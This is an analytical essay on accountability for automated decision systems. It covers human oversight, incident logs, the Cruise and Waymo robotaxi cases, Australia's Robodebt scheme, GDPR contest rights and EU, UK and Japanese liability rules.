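In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" itself does harm because it suggests safety but doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether their involvement makes any difference. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they would call the claim humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They want researchers to observe overseers at work and find out how often they override the software.

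*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes having a human in the loop as the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's national framework to new state laws. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher in Germany, complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

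Defenders of oversight accept much of this criticism. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they point out that oversight can involve more than correcting single outputs as they appear, and propose at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might notice over several weeks that the software was getting worse, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain it. Oversight would be effective if the whole arrangement made harm rarer or less severe.

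This is a convincing account of what oversight could be. The second layer could have caught the discrimination in the Commission's experiment, which was not visible in any single pair of applicants. But the account does little to defend an office where the only check is Maria, with 58 seconds per decision, and more layers could also give each person a reason to assume that somebody else is checking. The public could judge the city's oversight better if the city stopped announcing that "a human reviews every decision" and said instead that one official checks 80 of the 500 decisions each day and finds a stated share of the errors her managers plant.

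## Records, investigations and the right to challenge a decision

Even a good overseer misses some errors, so people need a way to have wrong decisions explained and corrected afterwards. Suppose the software in Maria's office wrongly refuses a man's housing benefit, and she misses the error before the letter goes out. He needs a record of how the software reached the decision, which he or someone acting for him can obtain. Someone has to investigate what went wrong, and he must be able to contest the refusal. If the software is making the same mistake with other applicants, an authority must be able to stop it.

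### What a record has to hold

Imagine that a city's automated traffic lights change while an elderly man is still crossing, and a car hits him. Investigators would need at least these entries:

| Entry | At this junction | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The sensor reported an empty crossing | Whether the software had the right information |
| Software version | An update arrived the night before | Whether the lights behaved differently last week |
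| Objective in force | The weight on pedestrians' time and the minimum crossing time | Whether the software departed from the council's choice or followed it |
| Output | The lights changed at 16:12:07 | What the software did |
| Alerts | A sensor warning appeared at 16:09 | Whether anyone could have known |
| Human actions and times | An operator closed the warning after four seconds | Whether anyone had a real chance to act |

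A log that kept the operator's actions but not the alerts would make it easy to blame one person for an impossible job. The four seconds the operator spent on one alert would look careless, because nobody could see that sixty others arrived in the same ten minutes. The software's objective is probably the easiest entry to forget because it changes so rarely, but without it nobody can tell whether the software malfunctioned or correctly carried out a bad policy.

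A United Nations regulation requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. A separate crash recorder saves readings such as speed and braking for about five seconds before an impact. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires that, if a car has several self-driving features, it be possible to tell which one was on at any moment. These records can establish whether a person or the software was driving. They may not explain why the software classified a lorry as open road, because the lane-keeping rule doesn't require the recorder to store camera images.

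The EU's AI Act covers far more systems but is vaguer. Once its postponed duties apply, high-risk systems will have to log events automatically, in enough detail for people to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies the log's contents only for software that identifies people at a distance. That log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A benefits office could usefully record who verified its system's results too.

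Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months will often be too short, since a cancer that software missed may be found almost two years after the screening. But keeping everything for a decade is also risky. The police would be interested in a log of who travelled where, for example, as they were in electricity readings in Sacramento.

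### Getting the record from the company that holds it

The organisation that holds the record often has the most to lose if others see it. A crash in San Francisco shows the risk of officials relying on a company's own account.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

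The car had recorded all of this. Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed them a video. The DMV later said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video in several meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. They also found that staff who knew about the dragging hadn't mentioned it, because they intended to rely on the video to show it.

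The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. It also admitted giving federal investigators a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

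Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business that had cost General Motors billions, but losing its permits did far more damage. If the rules had required Cruise to hand over the complete video file within a day, officials could have watched it without the company present, and the dispute over it might never have arisen.

Britain has tried to make concealment riskier for individuals through the Automated Vehicles Act. Regulators can demand information and interviews, and courts can enforce those demands. Giving false safety information or withholding it is an offence, and a more serious one if someone dies or is badly injured. Senior managers and a person the company has nominated can be liable. This personal liability may be the most useful part, because an employee who would stay silent to protect the company may speak up to avoid prosecution.

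These powers belong to regulators, and an injured pedestrian has much weaker ones. European data protection law lets people request their own personal data, which may include part of a log but probably not the software's settings or the alerts on an operator's screen.

### Investigating to learn and investigating to punish

After a crash, one investigator might want to know how to prevent the next one, and another who broke the law. They need much of the same evidence, but people will talk to them differently. An engineer who raised a braking threshold because her manager wanted fewer sudden stops is more likely to admit it if the admission can't get her fired.

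Britain therefore plans to separate the two. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who may not apportion blame or liability, modelled on the branches that already investigate air, rail and marine accidents. A different body will enforce the rules. The Department for Transport set out the division in its call for evidence:

| | Inspectors | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find causes and reduce future harm | Check that companies obey the law and their permissions |
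| Subject | Crashes and near misses, whoever seems to be at fault | Traffic offences, incidents and continuing compliance |
| Result | Reports and non-binding recommendations | Notices, fines, or a changed or withdrawn permission |

A data firewall will prevent the enforcement body from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The firewall seems to work in one direction only, since the department suggests that inspectors could reuse data regulators have already collected, which would spare companies a second request. Inspectors will have legal powers over people and premises, and obstructing them will be an offence. The committee that investigated the Iberian blackout, by contrast, had to rely on companies to volunteer their data.

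The inspectors could send recommendations to ministers, the police or manufacturers, any of whom could refuse them. That is tolerable if the refusal is public and somebody else can compel a change. The arrangement would work badly if the enforcement body waited for the inspectors' report instead of gathering its own evidence, because the firewall between them could then leave the enforcement body with nothing to act on. The department has also asked who should check that inspectors use their powers properly.

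London's supervised robotaxis are not authorised as self-driving vehicles, and inspectors can investigate an incident only if an authorised self-driving vehicle was on the road at the time. If one of these taxis hits a cyclist, the investigation will probably begin with the police and the safety driver, and the company's earlier decisions might not be examined. After the fatal crash in Tempe, federal investigators examined those decisions, while the prosecution concentrated on the person at the wheel.

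### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still put their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

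Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, so disputes such as the Uber drivers' case depend on whether that person's approval was more than a formality.

Sometimes two companies split a decision between them. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. It also said that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The lender could have replied that its staff made the decision using a score they couldn't explain. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling places the duty to explain the score on the company that knows how it works. It could also apply to other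 services, such as a hospital or benefits office that follows a supplier's risk score almost every time.

The same court ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but describing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

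Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act counts a decision as automated when no human was meaningfully involved, so token human approval should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

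A refused applicant has similar remedies in both systems, but Britain relies more heavily on the applicant to use them. Under the EU rule, the organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate a decision. The difference may be smaller for public services, because an EU government can pass a law authorising its own agencies to automate. How much protection people lose depends on how many would challenge a wrong decision, and Australian experience suggests very few would.

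### Robodebt

The Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview.

Before the scheme, officials compared the income people had reported to the welfare department with what employers had reported to the tax office. They picked about 20,000 of the most serious mismatches a year. For each one, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got pay details from the employer.

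Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, started with the tax office's figure for a person's earnings. Unless the person supplied better information, the software spread those earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year and receives 550 dollars a fortnight in benefits. She then finds a job and earns 26,000 dollars by the end of the year. Software that averages her earnings over the whole year records an income of 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, the software calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights. It bills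 her for 5,850 dollars and may add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

The department left her to prove this. It wrote to people telling them to go online and explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although it had said on its own website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. People who had moved house might never see a letter, and when they didn't reply, the software averaged their annual earnings. Others went online and confirmed their annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

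The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people contacted the department. It went ahead and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases it used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaging. The notices didn't explain the calculation. An explanation like the one the EU court later required could have been very short: the software assumed equal earnings every fortnight, and the debt would disappear if the person had earned nothing before July.

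Robodebt used no learning software, and very little about it was hard to understand. In 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines doesn't apply here, because people knew what the software would do and could have changed it.

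### Why the challenges failed for so long

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. Tribunal members ruled several times that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. Rulings at this level were not published, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of automation in Australian social services, tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the Robodebt errors. The study contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained the figures and let people correct them immediately.

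The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also looked into the scheme. Officials first gave him a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging. Only later did they give him the contrary advice from 2014, with an explanation for the change that Holmes found untrue. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then used his report to answer critics. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials did not act on the draft or have it finalised.

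When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Any agency can avoid defending a rule in court by giving way to each person who sues, while still applying the rule to everyone else. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser had concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It settled a second case by accepting a court declaration to the same effect. It eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.751 billion in debts.

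Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed reforms including plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed publishing important tribunal rulings and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. These proposals closely match the scheme's failures. For example, if the first tribunal defeats had been published, every later recipient could have used the same arguments.

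### What happened to the people responsible

In September 2024, the public service commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reports that two former heads of the department committed 25 of the breaches but faced no penalty because they had left the public service. One of the two insisted she had behaved with integrity. Four officials still in their jobs faced sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotions, though one retired before being sanctioned.

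Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It declined to investigate in 2024, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that this decision was overturned after an inspector found that the commission's head had ties to one of the six and had not adequately stepped aside.

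The new investigation took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither of them to prosecutors because, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible evidence and key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Britain's separation of inspectors from enforcers involves the same trade-off, since the public learns more about what happened but may have to accept less punishment.

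Ministers faced few consequences beyond damage to their reputations. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had "allowed cabinet to be misled" about the scheme's legality. Morrison called the findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated, according to AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme*. The anti-corruption commission did not find him corrupt and attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

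The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Three years later it had not published a draft. A public consultation ended in January 2025, and in September 2026 an MP, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill to require notice, reasons and a right of review, as Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports. The same article describes a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. Critics say it often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results. If so, the government has again removed a human check, even though human assessors still take part in the process.

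### The power to stop a service

A tribunal could cancel an individual debt, and the Ombudsman could make recommendations, but neither could halt Robodebt. Holmes thought it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but income averaging continued for almost three more years. Figures in the government's response show that about 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews, or roughly four in five, took place after early 2017.

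California acted much faster against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three of the company's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. Officers had to block it with their cars, and the patrol had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

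The DMV acted because the mistake kept happening, although nobody had been hurt in the construction zone. Seven Waymo cars had driven into closed freeway lanes on 18 May. The company then paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software. It resumed freeway rides in July, and the same kind of error returned within four months. This time the company must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* explains. It cannot simply decide for itself that its new software works. Unlike Robodebt, which made individuals disprove a debt, California requires the operator to prove that its service is safe.

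The order was also narrow. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a service, so Waymo could keep running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. A regulator that can only shut down a whole company may hesitate to act until somebody is badly hurt. The order doesn't apply outside California, but Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states as well. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

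One reasonable argument against banning Waymo from California freeways is that the ban might cause some injuries if people drive themselves instead. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a figure cited in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). But that figure is an average over all of Waymo's miles, so it is weak evidence of the danger to a road crew behind a row of cones, and the crew never agreed to take that risk.

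British ministers will have a similar power over authorised vehicles. They can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the company's consent after a single traffic offence by the vehicle. They can also suspend it on suspicion while they investigate, and the company can appeal. Suspension creates a problem for private owners, because whoever is in the driving seat would lose the legal immunity of a user-in-charge. The Act therefore requires measures to reduce the chance that people keep using a feature without knowing that its authorisation has changed.

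An automated service is easiest to stop when people can manage without it. Passengers can take another taxi, and nobody depended on the letters Robodebt sent. But an authority could not switch off software that pays benefits or balances a power grid unless staff or older equipment could take over, and someone has to pay for that backup in advance.

### When there is no decision to appeal

All these rights work best for someone who has received a decision, but nobody gets a letter about a bad traffic plan. At the junction described earlier, 300 pedestrians an hour each waited 30 seconds longer under plan A than they would have under plan B. Their extra waiting added up to two and a half hours for every hour the lights ran, but no pedestrian lost enough time to justify a complaint, and most would never know that another plan existed.

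The law mostly doesn't cover this kind of harm. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people about whom software has made a decision, and the lights made no decision about any particular pedestrian. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right doesn't apply to AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Residents could ask a court to review the council's original vote, but the time limit for such claims is often only a few months, and the effects of a plan may take longer to notice.

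Robodebt had a similar problem, even though every debt was open to appeal. A single debt calculated from averaged income looked like a clerical mistake, and the pattern became obvious only when newspapers and welfare groups compiled hundreds of stories. The Royal Commission recommended a public body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. Such a body would be useful for traffic lights as well as welfare, because it could use the logs to begin an investigation without waiting for a victim to come forward.

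A city could also give groups of residents the right to request a review of a junction. If, say, 200 people signed, the council would have to publish the junction's current objective, the average waits it had produced and the plans rejected under it, and then vote again on the weights. As in Boston, the people who complain would still tend to be those with time to collect signatures, so auditors would need to look hardest at the junctions nobody had complained about.

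## Who pays when an automated service causes harm

An investigation or an appeal can correct a service, but people injured by the service also need money, often long before anyone knows what went wrong. Countries have different rules about who pays. These rules determine how much the injured person has to prove and affect which company gains by making the service safer.

Suppose a driverless delivery van turns across a cycle lane and hits Tomas, a self-employed roofer cycling with a ladder. His leg is broken, and he cannot work for eight months and loses 60,000 euros. The crash has two possible causes, neither of which Tomas knows about. A week earlier, the software's developer had released an update that may have made the van worse at recognising cyclists with unusual loads. The delivery company had also put off cleaning one of the van's sensors.

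### One injury under four rules

| Rule | What Tomas must prove | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Who has most reason to make vans safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Somebody's carelessness caused his injury | Tomas, until he wins or settles | The careless company or its insurer | A company that expects to lose in court |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the van or its software caused his injury | The manufacturer or developer | Whichever of them their contracts make responsible | Manufacturer and developer |
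| Insurer pays first | The van caused the accident while driving itself | The van's insurer | The insurer, or a company it can recover from | The delivery company, through its premiums, and any company the insurer can sue |
| No-fault fund | An accident injured him | The fund | Everyone who pays the levy | Nobody in particular, unless unsafe companies pay more |

Fault is still the starting point in the United States. According to the National Law Review, a claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damages. If a human driver had hit Tomas, he could describe what the driver did wrong. Here he would need test results from one company and a cleaning schedule from another, and each has good reason to blame the other. If both companies took proper care, he would get no compensation.

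Under strict product liability, Tomas would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which helps him a great deal if the update was to blame. It helps much less if the dirty sensor was the cause, because the van might have been safe when clean. He would then have to prove that the delivery company was at fault.

Under an insurer-first rule, the insurer pays the injured person and then works out which company to pursue. A fund goes further and pays without establishing the cause. New Zealand has had one since 1974. It pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings after an accident, and in return injured people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Germany's federation of consumer organisations has suggested a narrower fund for harm from products, if future incidents show a need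 and the state does not have to finance it.

The rules also differ in how much reason they give the developer to improve its software. Suppose the software injures ten people a year, each of whom loses 60,000 euros, and the developer could prevent eight of the injuries by spending 400,000 euros a year. If it has to pay every victim, the improvement saves it 480,000 euros, more than the improvement costs. If only half the victims can prove fault, it saves 240,000 euros and loses money overall. If a fund pays the victims and the developer contributes 5% of the money, it saves only 24,000 euros. Under an insurer-first rule, the saving could be anywhere in between, because the developer saves only what insurers would have recovered from it. Tomas would probably prefer the fund, but future cyclists might be better off if the developer had to pay.

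### The EU's new product rules

The EU has chosen strict product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product however a company supplies it, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. A patient could therefore sue the maker of diagnostic software without first suing the doctor who signed the report.

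Tomas would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but courts could help him. If he offers enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, which matters because companies usually hold the logs. WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026) adds that the court may also require this evidence in a form he can understand. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court may also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The manufacturer can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

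Matthias argued that makers lose control of machines that go on learning after release. Under the directive, however, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update its software, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The developer can therefore be liable for a defect introduced by an update, for one that the software learned by itself, and for failing to send a safety update. This is a reasonable answer to Matthias where updates are routine, since a company that can replace the software overnight still has some control over it.

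His argument comes up again in the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as objective, so the developer would have to show that no available test could have found the problem, not just that it had never tested cyclists with ladders. Countries may drop the defence. Finland plans to do without it, while Germany and several others keep it, so a victim of the same unpredictable software could be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

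The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover property people use only for work, such as Tomas's ladder, or purely financial loss, so a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit would need to claim under another law.

Each of the 27 EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most appear likely to be late. At least five have passed laws. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, though Eversheds Sutherland still counted Lithuania as unfinished in early November. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces* reports that Latvia's parliament adopted a law covering software two days later.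 Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, Matheson reports.

Germany has gone further than the directive by letting its courts order disclosure from companies and authorities that are not being sued, so Tomas could sue the van's manufacturer and still get records from the delivery company. But if a third party withholds evidence, the court will not presume a defect, and third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets.

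### The directive that the EU gave up

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the product rules and cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some circumstances, presume that a proven fault had caused what the AI did. The proposal could have helped Tomas claim against the delivery company over the dirty sensor, which the Product Liability Directive does not do.

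The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among the lawmakers. It formally withdrew the text later that year. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) links the withdrawal to wider European worries about over-regulation, which followed the American turn towards deregulation. Both explanations could be true, since governments that worry about over-regulation are less likely to agree on a new liability law. National fault rules still apply, so a person harmed by an organisation's use of AI faces much the same difficulties as before.

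### Insurers in Britain, operators in Japan

Britain made its choice for vehicles in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer has to pay if four conditions hold, as Anthony Gold Solicitors set out:

- The vehicle caused the accident while it was driving itself.
- The accident happened on a road or in another public place in Great Britain.
- The vehicle had insurance at the time.
- An insured person or anyone else suffered damage, which includes injury, as a result.

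Tomas would meet all four if the accident happened in Leeds and the van had no safety driver. The insurer could reduce his payment if he was partly to blame, for instance by riding through a red light. Otherwise, he would not need to know about the update or the sensor.

The insurer would pay. Gardner, in *Automated Vehicles Act*, expects insurers to recover their money from whichever party was at fault, probably the authorised self-driving entity or the licensed operator, using data those companies have to share. But an insurer can recover only from someone who would have been liable to Tomas under ordinary law, and British product law, which dates from 1987, does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend it to software and AI. Its final report is not due until late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.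 Until then, insurers may bear part of the cost of bad software and pass it on to delivery companies through higher premiums. Delivery companies cannot fix the code themselves, though they can switch to a safer supplier.

No one yet knows how well the rule works, because Britain has no authorised self-driving vehicles and insurers have had no ordinary claims to pay under it.

In Japan, the organisation that runs the vehicle usually pays. Under a 1955 law, whoever operates a car for their own benefit must pay for injuries unless they can prove that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. A delivery company could hardly ever prove all three. In 2018 a transport ministry study group recommended keeping this rule for automated cars and making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers. Tomas would probably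 be compensated as well in Osaka as in Leeds, and the delivery company could not defend itself by blaming the developer.

Outside road traffic, Japan has written no new liability rules for AI. Guidance from the economy ministry interprets existing law on negligence and defective products, and liability depends largely on whether the AI only assists a person's judgement or replaces it. The product liability law covers only physical goods, so it would apply to a faulty diagnostic program only if a court treated the program as part of a device. The guidance can make litigation more predictable, but it does not bind the courts.

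### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

Drivers must supervise Autopilot constantly, and McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let Autopilot work on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

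On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer. After the trial, Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

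Unlike the prosecutors after the Tempe crash, the jury considered not only the driver's conduct but also decisions Tesla had made years before. It could do so because a civil jury may divide fault, while a prosecutor has to charge somebody with a crime. The trial also brought out evidence, including data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find but an expert for the victims recovered.

The 33% figure is harder to interpret, because jurors do not have to explain why they chose it rather than 20% or 50%, and it does not measure causal responsibility in Douer and Meyer's sense. In Florida, the jury's division of blame also limits what victims can collect, since each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share. McGee's share came to more than 86 million dollars, which very few drivers could pay. Without the punitive damages, a finding that the driver was mostly to blame would have left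 the victims to collect most of their compensation from someone who probably could not pay it. Insurer-first rules avoid this problem because the insurer pays the victim in full before anyone divides the blame.

### Whether payment keeps anyone responsible

Compensation could solve much of the responsibility gap problem, since victims can receive it without any finding of blame. Tomas needs his rent paid more than he needs to know which engineer approved the update. If the developer has to pay each time the service causes harm, it also has a reason to find out what went wrong without waiting for an investigator.

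A promise to pay might help keep human overseers competent. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) notes that a buyer cannot tell from a service's output whether the people behind it could still step in if the software failed. Bauer argues that only a supplier that has kept such people can afford to promise a large payment if they fail. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, supports this with a mathematical model but no data. The promise also works only if the customer can prove the failure, the courts will enforce the payment, and the supplier has the money. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026, which makes the last condition harder to meet.

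The main objection is that a company that only has to pay for injuries can treat them as an ordinary expense. If the improvement to the van's software cost 500,000 euros a year instead of 400,000, it would still save only 480,000, so the developer would do better to pay for eight broken legs every year. Some economists would defend this because the extra money could prevent more harm elsewhere. But the developer has in effect chosen how much a broken leg matters compared with its costs, and neither Tomas nor anyone he voted for took part in that choice. A council makes the same kind of choice in public when it weights pedestrians' time.

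The sums also tend to understate the harm. If one victim in five never makes a claim, even the cheaper improvement is no longer worthwhile, because it costs 400,000 euros and saves only 384,000. Punitive damages can make up for this, but they are rare outside the United States. Most European courts award only what the victim has lost.

Evidence that liability makes people more careful is mixed. In the 1970s, several American states limited drivers' liability by having each driver's own insurer pay. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that this led to more traffic deaths, but David Loughran of the RAND Corporation found no clear effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they could be killed. A software company faces no such danger and employs people to watch its costs, so liability might well affect it more.

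Compensation can also end the search for an explanation. In the months after the Florida verdict, Tesla settled other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes on confidential terms. The families presumably thought the settlements worth accepting, but the public learned little about what the cars had done. If an insurer pays Tomas within a month, he avoids years of litigation, but a court may never hear about the update. Payment therefore covers liability well but does little for accountability, unless an inspector or regulator investigates the harm regardless of whether the victim has been paid.

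### Duties of named managers

A company can treat a fine as an expense, but a director who may lose money or a career has a more personal reason to ask about an update to an automated system. Britain has held senior managers personally accountable at banks since 2016 and at almost all other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The conduct regulator also bars firms from paying these fines for their employees.

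In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which failed at once. Many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly, and some problems lasted until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and, in 2022, fines of £48.65 million. In 2023 a regulator also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the platform and had not done enough to check that assurance.

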